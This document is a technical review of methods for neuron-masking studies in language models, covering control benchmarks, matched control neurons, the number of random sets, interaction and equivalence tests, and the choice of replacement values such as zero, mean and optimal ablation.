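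Several results suggest that format strongly affects the scores. Llama 2-7B scored 0% on GSM8K before any masking, so the search found "mathematics" neurons in a model that got no problems right, and masking them couldn't lower the score. On the emotion test, masking the largest set of selected neurons reduced accuracy from 17.6% to 0%, while masking random neurons reduced it only to 17.4%. A model that could no longer recognise emotions but still named one each time would sometimes be right by luck, so a score of exactly zero suggests that it had stopped giving valid answers.

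Huang and colleagues also trained only the selected neurons, about 0.15% of the total, on GSM8K. After one pass through the data, the score rose from 0% to 24.5%, while training the same number of random neurons left it at 0%. But they describe the task as requiring some skill at multiple choice, and if each problem had four options, guessing would give 25%. The experiment covered two models and various sets of neurons. A few runs stayed below 6% on GSM8K, and all but one of the rest scored between 23% and 28%. The training may have taught the models to name an option but not to solve the problems.

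They found that training the GSM8K neurons also improved performance on a second mathematics dataset by 22%, with little effect on other subjects. This would be good evidence for a mathematical capability if the two datasets had different formats, because learning a shared format would improve performance on both.

### The same sums in three formats

Naganna and colleagues addressed this problem by giving three Llama 3 models the same kinds of sums in three formats, as symbols, Python code and word problems. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by how much the answer changed when they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a different sum. They kept only the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats.

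The three lists agreed most when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they grew longer. So the neurons that mattered most were also the most likely to matter in every format. Replacing the shared neurons' activations with their averages sharply reduced the signal for the right answer in held-out prompts, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors with the top 50 neurons per layer. For multiplication it corrected 80% to 85%, and copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

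This is much stronger evidence than a fall in a benchmark score. It shows that the same neurons matter in formats that look quite different, and that their activations carry information about the particular answer. The neurons that Yavuz found with questions about capitals failed a similar test.

This doesn't show that the neurons do the arithmetic, because the successful run had already computed or nearly computed the answer, and the copied activations may only have carried it over. The neurons' apparent functions fit this possibility. When the researchers sorted the shared addition neurons by the patterns they responded to or promoted, about 1,800 of the 2,300 labels for the symbolic format concerned the result of the sum, such as its range or last digit, rather than the numbers being added.

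The next token is also always a number in all three formats, so some of the shared neurons may help the model write numbers of any kind. Masking these neurons while the model copies a number from the prompt or recalls the year of a famous event would show how many are specific to arithmetic.

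## Control benchmarks and control neurons

An unchanged score on a control benchmark is evidence of specificity only if general damage would have lowered that score. Control neurons should resemble the selected neurons in everything that affects the damage except the supposed capability. Without these controls, a few units that the model needs for almost any output could be mistaken for the place where one capability is stored.

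### Units whose loss breaks everything

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of units whose masking would severely damage a model. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token Wikipedia passage and ranked units by how much their activations changed. They then masked the top unit, the top two, and so on until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose tenfold. The paper calls these units "neurons", but they belong to the model's projection matrices, mostly the down-projection, and are not feed-forward neurons in the usual sense.

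Masking 3 to 45 units broke all 21 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-7B, masking three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to more than 10²¹. The effect was mildest in Qwen2.5-32B, where masking 45 units raised perplexity from 7.4 to 101. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the search found the same three units for 16 passages in five languages, as expected if those units have a general function.

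The masked Llama models must have been confidently predicting the wrong tokens, rather than just being uncertain. Their perplexities were between 380,000 and 3.9 million, while a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for the Llama 3 family. When asked for the capital of France, the largest masked Llama model wrote a row of backslashes.

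In two small models, Qin and colleagues also masked every subset of the four critical units. The table gives the resulting perplexity.

| Units masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Someone who masked these units one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. The middle rows are more worrying for a masking study because a mask that happens to include two or three such units slightly impairs all of the model's capabilities. This general damage can look selective if the target benchmark is harder than the control.

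Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used a different method to find what they call keystone neurons. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a sum in Chinese, and looked for units that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four. Their units also include rows and columns of the attention matrices. Masking between 22 and 11,483 of them, at most 0.24% of the total, reduced all 19 models' scores on four benchmarks to zero. When they repeated the search with other prompts, the sets overlapped by 74% to 97%.

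Ji and colleagues ran several controls on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 90 keystone neurons. Masking 90 random units from a single type of matrix, such as the feed-forward down-projections, never lowered a score by more than five points. Masking the units with the largest weights did more harm but left the model working, lowering its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 71.3% to 67.6%. Random masking reduced all four scores to zero only when it covered roughly a tenth of all units. Therefore, neither the location of the 90 keystone neurons nor the size of their weights explains their importance.

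### What a score of zero measures

Qin and colleagues tested three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, facts, mathematics (two benchmarks), programming and following instructions. Masking three to seven units reduced each model's score to 0.0000 on every benchmark. A researcher who ran only the science test could have concluded that three units hold a model's knowledge of science. Qin and colleagues conclude instead that the units control core language processing, which fits the garbled output much better.

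The science test, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, so a model with no science knowledge that still picked an option each time would score about 25%. The unmasked models scored only 19% to 37%, which left little room to observe a loss of knowledge. A score of zero shows that the masked models had stopped giving usable answers, but not whether the knowledge was still in the weights.

For MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice test, Qin and colleagues accepted only answers in the exact form "The answer is (X)" within 50 tokens. For GPQA they also accepted a letter on its own, but they failed any response that they judged incoherent. They scored the programming test on whether they could extract code from the response, and one of the mathematics tests on whether the response showed signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and the word "therefore". These last two scores don't measure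 whether an answer is right, even in an unmasked model.

The 50-token limit may also explain why one unmasked model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, did worse than guessing on GPQA. Its developers trained it to reason at length, so it may often have reached the limit before answering.

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) directly compared two answer formats. They identified groups of units that tend to be active together in the output of the feed-forward blocks, then masked ten groups, which made up less than 2% of the units. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 54.4% for GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned as a classifier. It fell from 84.4% to zero for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had to write its answer in response to a prompt.

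A fine-tuned classifier always chooses one of the two labels, so it should score about 50% even if masking destroys its ability to do the task. A prompted model can write anything, and any answer other than a label counts as wrong. The models and the masked units also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer format, but it shows how the format determines the score a model falls to when it loses an ability. If the target benchmark required written answers and the control let a classifier choose between two labels, a mask that destroyed both abilities would appear to do twice as much damage to the target.

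A model can also score well above 50% on a benchmark without showing the ability it tests. Liu and colleagues used CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. The Qwen model scored 69.13% unmasked, and scored the same when they masked everything except the units in 64, 128, 256 or 512 groups. An unrelated model, ChatGLM3-6B, also scored exactly 69.13% in all four masked conditions. About 69% of the test sentences are acceptable, so both models were almost certainly calling every sentence acceptable. A researcher who used CoLA as a control here might conclude from the stable score that a mask had spared grammatical judgement, when the model had shown none before masking.

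Researchers can catch these problems by reporting how often a masked model gives a valid answer, how often it chooses each option, and its accuracy on the valid answers alone. They can also compare the model's logits for the permitted options, which doesn't require the model to write anything. If a masked model that produces gibberish still gives the right option the highest logit more often than chance, some of its knowledge has survived.

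### Difficulty and the length of the answer

A model's benchmark score can also collapse when its perplexity rises only modestly. Ji and colleagues report that masking the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B reduced its MMLU score from 82.1% to zero but raised its perplexity on a collection of web text only from 15.7 to 19.5. A random mask on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its perplexity on the same text by about the same proportion, and that model still scored 57.9% on MMLU. The masked Qwen model could evidently still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its MMLU score of zero may come from something narrower than a loss of language ability, such as a failure to finish its reasoning or to state an answer in the expected form.

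In the same study, Ji and colleagues also masked 126 random units in Qwen3-8B, as many as it has keystone neurons. The model's score on Math500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. Its MMLU score went from 82.1% to 82.4%, and its score on the programming test EvalPlus fell by less than two points. This loss is as clearly selective as those reported in most studies of specialised neurons, even though the units were chosen at random.

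The score on MGSM, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, rose slightly from 84.2% to 85.6%, which suggests that the mask hadn't removed the model's mathematical ability. Competition problems are harder and need much longer solutions, with more chances to make a mistake or run out of tokens. The pattern across models fits this explanation, since the random masks also lowered Math500 scores by 14 to 23 points in three models trained on long chains of reasoning, but by only one point in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

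Ji and colleagues also masked random sets of increasing size in that Llama model. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

| Random units masked | MMLU | Math500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| 1,408 | 70.5 | 47.8 | 80.2 | 53.7 |
| 8,576 | 57.9 | 22.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| 14,272 | 49.7 | 13.0 | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| 43,136 | 21.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 144,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

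Masking 8,576 random units lowers the model's score by 13 points on MMLU and 28 on Math500. If masking a set of supposed mathematics neurons had the same effect, it would not be evidence that they are specific to mathematics, since random damage also lowers Math500 more than MMLU. A random mask of the same size as the selected set does too little damage to show this pattern, so a second control should use a larger random mask that lowers MMLU by about as much as the selected mask does. If the selected neurons are specific to mathematics, masking them should lower Math500 by clearly more than this larger random mask does.

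In the table, masking 43,136 units leaves MMLU at 21.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, and Math500 at zero, since it has no options to guess from. The further fall in MMLU to zero can't measure lost knowledge, because a model that was only guessing would have scored higher.

A good control benchmark therefore needs the same answer format as the target, similar unmasked accuracy, and answers of similar length. For multi-step arithmetic problems, the control might ask who is holding a ball after a series of passes, with as many passes as the arithmetic has steps. Both tests would require the model to read a story, track something through several steps and write a short answer, but only the target would require arithmetic. Matching accuracy alone isn't enough, because the same damage to the model can affect two equal scores differently. In the table, accuracy on EvalPlus starts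 close to accuracy on Math500 but falls more slowly.

### What control neurons should match

A random set of the same size controls for how many neurons a mask removes, but selected neurons usually differ from random ones in other ways. They tend to be more active, have larger weights and lie in particular layers. Any of these differences could explain a larger effect from masking the selected neurons.

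Masking even a plain random set of units can cause most of the loss seen when masking selected ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical contrast and replaced their activations with an average. Accuracy on held-out sentence pairs fell by 7.88%. Doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, about three-quarters as much. Without this control, the effect of choosing those particular units would seem much larger than it was.

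Ji and colleagues' comparison with high-weight units shows how much weight size can affect the result of masking. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they masked the units with the largest weights, using as many units as there are keystone neurons. This lowered MMLU from 75.7% to 45.2% and Math500 from 74.8% to 10.8%, while masking the same number of random units left the scores at 74.5% and 68.8%. A selection method that happened to favour large weights could therefore find a set whose masking lowers scores much more than masking random neurons, without having found anything to do with the task.

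The property used to match controls can change the conclusion. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared the effect of removing one attention head with that of removing control heads. Removing the head did 2.8 times as much damage as removing a control with similar activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing a control with output weights of similar size. The first comparison alone would have made the head seem much more important than the second suggests.

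*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches its control on how much the mask changes the residual stream, rather than on a property of the masked units. It masks features, which are directions in the activations that a second model has learned to identify. It measures the length of the vector that removing the selected features subtracts from the residual stream. It then adds other features to a control set in random order until removing them would subtract a vector of nearly the same length. The control set may therefore contain more features than the selected set.

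Control neurons can be matched to the selected neurons by number or by the size of their combined output. Suppose that on a typical prompt the combined output of 100 selected neurons is a vector of length 6, while that of 100 random neurons has length 0.5. Masking 100 of each then compares a large disturbance with a small one. Matching the length might take thousands of random neurons, or a few hundred very active ones. Neither control is always right. Matching by number tests whether masking the selected neurons has more effect than masking typical neurons, while matching by length tests whether it has more effect than masking other neurons with equally large outputs. A claim about a specific capability needs the second test.

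Neurons selected for a different task make a better test of specificity than any random set. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), the two kinds of control lead to different conclusions. Li and Subramani looked for the components of five models that mattered on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science. They used 1,000 examples of each task to select the components and 200 others to test them. Their random controls had the same number of attention heads and the same number of whole feed-forward blocks as the selected sets. On most tasks, removing the selected components did more damage than removing the random controls.

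But removing the components selected for a different task lowered accuracy nearly as much. With one scoring method, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did on average. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. This suggests that the components the random control had shown to be important were important for nearly all the tasks.

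Individual neurons gave a better result, because performance on a task fell much more when its own neurons were masked than when another task's were. However, each task's set was limited to neurons that recurred in at least half of its examples, and these made up only about 4% of the neurons the search found for a typical example.

A control set from another task must be found with the same search method as the target set. Otherwise, a difference in their effects might reflect the methods more than the tasks. For whole components, Li and Subramani found that sets that one of their two methods selected for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while sets that the two methods selected for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

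### Why one random set is not enough

Most neurons do little on their own and a few are critical, so the effect of a random mask depends heavily on whether it includes a critical one. Suppose each random set contains 5% of a model's neurons and losing one particular neuron causes severe damage. A single set has a 95% chance of missing that neuron. The chance that ten sets all miss it is 60% (0.95¹⁰), but about 16 of 320 sets should include it. A researcher who tests only one set will usually see almost no damage and occasionally see severe damage, and neither result is enough to show what random masking normally does.

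*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) gives an extreme example with whole layers. It removed five random sets of six layers from a small Qwen model. The one set that included the first layer gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The average over all five is about 41,000, far from any of the five results. If removing a selected set of layers gave a perplexity of 5,000, it would seem much less damaging than random removal when compared with this average, even though it was far worse than four of the five random sets.

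The damage from masking random sets of smaller units also varies widely. Qin and colleagues masked 1,000 random units of the feed-forward up-projections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity rose from 17.9 before masking to an average of 112.8, with a standard deviation of 191.4. Since few draws can have improved the model much, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that many draws did modest damage and a few did a great deal.

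Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, used enough random sets to deal with this problem. He studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code, and measured how strongly each feed-forward neuron responds to Python constructs such as the `for` loop. To separate the construct from the word, he subtracted the neuron's response to the same word in a comment, a string or a name. He called the top 5% of neurons for each construct (7,373 of the model's 147,456) its carriers.

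He then zeroed the carriers of 16 constructs and measured the model's prediction loss at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. In the final model, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than zeroing random sets of the same size. A nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms. Zeroing the carriers of `try`, which handles errors, raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than zeroing random sets did, equivalent to dividing the probability of the right token by about 380.

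Wilam also compared each construct's carriers with 320 random sets of neurons. A few random sets hit critical neurons and did far more damage than the rest, and the spread kept growing as he drew more sets. Standard deviations were therefore a poor measure of how much more damage the carriers did, so he ranked the carriers against the random sets instead. In the final model, for 8 of the 16 constructs, masking the carriers did more damage than masking any of their 320 random sets. Early in training, this was true for only 2.

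With ranking, the number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. If the selected set were no different from N random sets, it would have a 1 in N + 1 chance of doing the most damage. With one random set that chance is 50%, so beating it means very little. With 20 it is 4.8%, just enough for a single test at the usual 5% level. For 16 constructs, a standard correction for multiple tests requires the smallest p-value to be at most 5%/16, or 0.3125%. This makes 320 random sets barely enough, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/321, or 0.3115%.

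The eight constructs that didn't beat every random set may still depend on their carriers, because one unlucky random set is enough to make a construct fail the comparison. The carriers of the other eight may not be specific to a single construct. Wilam found that the carriers of the `for` loop are concentrated among neurons that also carry many other constructs. To test for specificity, he would have to zero the carriers of one construct and measure the loss on the others.

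Studies with many separate comparisons sometimes draw one random set for each. *DV-Lens* (2026) changed selected columns of a model's weight matrices under thousands of combinations of model, concept and setting, and paired each combination with one random set of columns of similar length. The selected columns had the intended effect 30.8% of the time on average, and the random ones 3.1%. The overall gap is unlikely to be due to luck because it is averaged over so many draws, but a single draw is weak evidence about any one combination. *DV-Lens* notes that it doesn't measure how much the result would vary between random sets.

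### Comparing the two falls

Even with well-matched controls, researchers often wrongly conclude that a mask harmed the target and spared the control when only the drop in the target score is statistically significant. Suppose that a mask lowers the target score by 4 points and the control score by 2, each with a standard error of 1.5. The target's drop is 2.7 times its standard error, which is significant (p = 0.008), while the control's drop is 1.3 times its standard error, which isn't (p = 0.18).

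But the claim is about the difference between the two falls, which is 2 points. When the benchmarks contain different questions, the standard error of that difference is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.1 points. The difference is smaller than its standard error (p = 0.35), so it is almost no evidence that the mask harmed the target more than the control.

Suppose that each benchmark has 400 questions and that the mask changes 36 answers on each. On the target, 26 go from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, a net loss of 16 answers, or 4 points. On the control, 22 go from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right, a net loss of 8 answers, or 2 points. These counts give the standard errors above. If two of the target's losses had been gains and two of the control's gains had been losses, both scores would have fallen by 3 points.

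This mistake is common in other sciences. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes it, and *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found it in 111 of 200 articles that claimed a treatment or trait affected the sexes differently. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites a survey of 520 neuroscience articles that found the mistake in about half of those whose design made it possible.

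Separate tests can also hide a real difference. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* gives an example with p-values of 0.908 and 0.174. Neither is significant, but the plotted data suggest that the effect may have changed. In a second example, the p-values are 0.037 and 0.116, so only the first is significant, but the plotted data show no sign of a change.

The right test is one for an interaction, which *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes as a "difference of differences". In a masking study, the researcher subtracts the drop in the control benchmark score from the drop in the target benchmark score and tests whether the result differs from zero. To include control neurons, the researcher does the same subtraction for them and compares the two results. Suppose masking the selected neurons lowers the target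 score by 4 points and the control score by 2, while masking the control neurons lowers them by 3 and 2. The selected neurons then have an extra selective effect of (4 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 1 point.

If the true difference between the two falls were 2 points, the researcher would need about 3,500 questions on each benchmark, instead of 400, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same questions for both masks helps, because the researcher can then compare the masks question by question. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes paired comparisons of targeted and matched random masks on 100 text examples. But a paired test over questions shows only whether the selected set differs from the random sets the researcher drew, so adding questions can't make up for having too few random sets.

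A significant interaction between mask and benchmark doesn't rule out a single shared ability behind both benchmarks. The control should therefore be a random mask that covers enough additional neurons to do about as much overall damage as the selected mask. If it produces the same difference between the drops in the two benchmark scores, the interaction comes from the benchmarks and not from the selected neurons.

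Showing that the mask spared the control requires a separate test. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the control's fall runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points, so the mask may have lowered the control score as much as the target score. If a benchmark is small enough, its result will nearly always be non-significant, regardless of the mask's effect.

An equivalence test deals with this by requiring evidence that any change is small. The researcher first states the largest change that would count as negligible, which should be well below the loss on the target. With a margin of 2 points, the control passes if the 90% confidence interval for its change lies entirely between −2 and 2. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a fall of 2 points or more and one against a rise of that size.

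Suppose the control score falls by 0.5 points. With a standard error of 1.5, the 90% interval runs from −2.0 to 3.0, so the fall is not significant, but the control fails the equivalence test. With a standard error of 0.6, the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and the control passes. Reducing the standard error that far would take about 2,500 questions instead of 400. A study with several control benchmarks should apply the test to each separately.

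A benchmark whose score can't fall will easily pass an equivalence test. The CoLA score that stayed at exactly 69.13% would pass with any margin. Before relying on a control benchmark, researchers should therefore find another mask that lowers its score, such as a larger random one, and check that the score falls because the model gives wrong answers rather than because it stops answering.

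## What the masked activation is replaced with

Masking replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the result can depend on the value chosen. For example, Yavuz's 12 neurons mattered when he set them to zero but not when he copied in values from other questions. Comparing selected neurons with random ones won't reveal this dependence if both sets are only ever set to zero.

### Four replacement values

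Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of prompts. Resampling uses the value from a different prompt, usually one drawn at random. Patching uses the value from a prompt the researcher picked because it differs from the original in a known way, such as asking about Sweden instead of France.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference between zeroing and mean ablation by splitting the activation on a prompt x into two parts:

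activation(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the average over the reference set and δ(x) is the deviation on this prompt. Zeroing removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps μ and removes only δ(x). Resampling also keeps μ, but exchanges δ(x) for the deviation on another prompt.

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2 over questions about capitals, and is 3 on the France question and 1 on the Sweden question. On the France question, zeroing lowers the activation by 3, mean ablation lowers it by 1, and resampling, which here copies in the Sweden value, lowers it by 2. The Sweden value may also make the model more likely to answer Stockholm, so resampling can do more damage than mean ablation. If the activation were 2 on every question, mean ablation and resampling would change nothing, but zeroing would still lower it by 2.

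The reference set from which replacement values are taken determines what information masking removes. A neuron that is active on every question about capitals and inactive on questions about chemistry carries information about the topic. Masking removes that information if the replacement values come from chemistry questions, but not if they come from other capital questions.

### Twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal

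In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered the ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm", after seeing three worked examples. He searched two of the model's layers for neurons that, when zeroed, lowered the logit margin. He took the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by a gradient estimate, and changed their activations only at the last token of the prompt.

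Other checks besides the comparison with random neurons seemed to support localisation. The neurons' separate effects added up almost perfectly to their joint effect (R² = 0.99), and no pair interacted noticeably. The subsets that mattered most for a question also mattered most when he reworded it. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons cut the margin by 24%, nearly as much as on the original questions.

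He then tried other replacements on the original questions.

| Replacement for the 12 neurons | Median change in margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Values from a capital question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a capital question with the other correct letter | +1% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |

The neurons' activations had a typical magnitude of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. If a neuron averages 2.53 on the other questions and has an activation of 2.65 on the question about France, zeroing it removes 2.65 times its output vector from the residual stream. Mean ablation removes 0.12 times that vector, about 1/22 as much. If all 12 neurons were like this one and the margin changed in proportion, mean ablation would cut the margin by about 1.2% (27%/22), even if every deviation helped the right answer.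 Some deviations will help and others will hurt, so the expected effect is near zero.

The neurons give nearly the same signal for every question, but they probably don't just favour one letter. A fixed push towards "A" would help when A is right and hurt when B is right, yet the same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did after Yavuz swapped the two options. The neurons more likely work through later layers, perhaps by setting how strongly those layers act on an answer found elsewhere.

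Yavuz drew all the replacement values from capital questions, so the neurons could still carry information specific to geography. Values from two-option chemistry questions would test this. If those values also left the margin unchanged, the neurons would probably have more to do with the format than with the topic. The result also doesn't extend to every set of neurons that zeroing identifies. In Yavuz's second study, on questions that need two facts, values from other questions harmed performance about as much as zeros did.

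### How the search affects the result

In other studies the replacement made little difference. Li and Subramani repeated their comparison of six tasks with mean ablation. They measured the extra accuracy a model lost when they masked a task's neurons instead of random ones, as a share of its original accuracy. This was 0.49 under both zeroing and mean ablation for neurons found with one search method, and 0.50 under zeroing and 0.45 under mean ablation for neurons found with the other. The neurons looked slightly more specific to their tasks under mean ablation. With one search method, masking a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 36.1 points more than masking another task's neurons did, compared with 29.4 points under zeroing. With the other, the gap was 30.7 points under mean ablation and 26.8 under zeroing.

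Each masked activation was replaced with its average over altered versions of the task's own prompts, which kept the format but changed the answer. This replacement would have preserved any signal that was constant across the task, so most of the damage must have come from losing activations that vary between examples. That is better evidence than zeroing alone could provide that the neurons carry information about the particular question.

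Li and Subramani's result may differ from Yavuz's because they chose neurons differently. Yavuz's gradient estimate for zeroing multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the margin changes with that activation. Li and Subramani's methods multiply the *difference* between the neuron's activations on the original and altered prompts by a similar rate. Suppose the rate is 0.1 for two neurons. The first has activations of 2.65 on the original prompt and 2.53 on the altered one, and the second has 1.2 and 0.2. The zeroing estimate scores them 0.265 and 0.12, so the nearly constant neuron ranks higher. The difference-based estimate scores them 0.012 and 0.1, so the neuron that varies more ranks higher.

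A search designed for one replacement may do badly with another. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that ranked components well when activations were replaced with values from another prompt did much less well when activations were set to zero. A weak effect from mean ablation may mean that the neurons carry no prompt-specific content, or that the search selected for large constant signals and missed the neurons that do.

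Zeroing and mean ablation can also give similar results for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) masked the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems. Zeroing them lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6% and an arithmetic score by 60.2%, while mean ablation lowered them by 36.3% and 55.4%. These differences are no larger than the variation between samples of questions, so the heads' effect on arithmetic evidently depends mostly on the part of their output that varies between prompts.

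### Activations the model never meets in normal use

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways that replacing an activation can harm a model's performance, called deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used, and only this kind of harm shows that the masked component was supplying information. Spoofing inserts misleading information. The new value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never occurred in training, so that later layers respond unpredictably.

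As Yavuz notes, Zhang and Nanda had already shown in 2023 that conclusions from patching depend on how researchers alter the prompt and which score they measure. Li and Janson list Zhang and Nanda's paper among those that recommend copying activations from a closely matched prompt. Such a prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the copied activations conflict less with those the researcher didn't change. But researchers have to design matching prompts for each task, which is hard for a broad benchmark.

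Li and Janson instead propose *optimal ablation*, which replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the masked model's predictions closest, on average, to those of the unmasked model. They find this constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the damage from different constants, and the best constant does no more damage than that average. Any extra damage from zeroing, mean ablation or random resampling must therefore come from spoofing.

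They compared the methods on attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, using the task of working out from a sentence which of two people receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So roughly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from using zero as the replacement value. That share could be smaller when only a few feed-forward neurons are masked, because many such neurons are close to zero on most prompts anyway. It should be large for neurons like Yavuz's, since a constant near 2.5 would restore almost all of their effect.

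*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) gives a formula that approximates the best constant without a search:

c = (Σ h·a − Σ g) / Σ h.

The sums run over prompts, a is the unit's activation, g is the slope of the loss at that activation, and h measures how sharply the loss curves there. Suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 3 on two prompts, with curvatures of 3 and 1 and slopes that add up to 0.4. The constant is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3 − 0.4) / 4, or 1.4, while the ordinary mean is 2. The formula moves the constant towards the activation on the first prompt, where a wrong value raises the loss more. It assumes that the loss follows a simple curve, which may fail when a mask changes a lot at once.

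The mean can itself be an abnormal value. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, its mean of 2 never occurs. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found some units whose activations had two peaks like this, and proposed replacing each unit's activation with its most common value. When they masked a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, the share of next tokens it predicted correctly fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with the most common value, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero. Replacing the activations with values from random characters, random tokens or generated text lowered it to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

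Resampling was by far the most damaging replacement in Pochinkov and colleagues' study but had almost no effect in Yavuz's. The source of the values could explain much of this difference. Yavuz took them from very similar questions, while Pochinkov and colleagues filled half of the attention units with values from unrelated text. They also masked far more of the model.

Researchers could try to avoid the problem by checking that the altered activations look normal. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their usual distribution. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it activates pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance from normal activations can distinguish the two cases. They planted extra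 pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit fired only when its input exceeded the highest value reached on any test prompt, so the pathways were inactive in normal use. They then changed activations in the residual stream to make the model give a different answer, and switched the planted pathways off to see which of the successful changes had depended on them.

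On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from normal activations had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 for detecting successes that depended on a planted pathway. These scores are below chance, which means the changed activations in those cases tended to be closer to normal than the ones in genuine successes. Showing that a replacement lies within a neuron's usual range therefore doesn't show that the model then computed its answer normally.

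Liu and Chen had more success with later layers. They kept each later feed-forward neuron within its range from normal runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This measure had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of activations was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

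It isn't clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful changes depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one type of search on a grammar task. The problem may be more common in masking studies, because they usually count any wrong answer, which is easier to cause by accident than the particular answer Liu and Chen required. Researchers could adapt Liu and Chen's test by masking the neurons, holding later neurons within their normal ranges, and checking how much of the performance loss remains.

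### Keeping only the selected components

Zeros can also make a set of components look more sufficient than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had linked to a prediction and replaced all the others. The model made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it was a resampled value. Some of the replaced components normally lower the prediction's logit. Zeroing them removes that effect, so the logit can be higher than in the intact model.

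A study that uses zeros to test both necessity and sufficiency may therefore exaggerate both. Comparing the model's full set of next-token probabilities gives some protection, because an answer that became too likely would count as a change unless the model was already almost certain of it. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison for the six neurons involved in choosing a word after "an".

### The case for zeroing

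*Thinking Sparks!* tried mean ablation on two sets of attention heads, one linked to reasoning and one taken from the base model. Masking either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the method hardly distinguished them. The study used zeroing instead, and treats a large effect only as evidence that removing the heads completely impairs the model.

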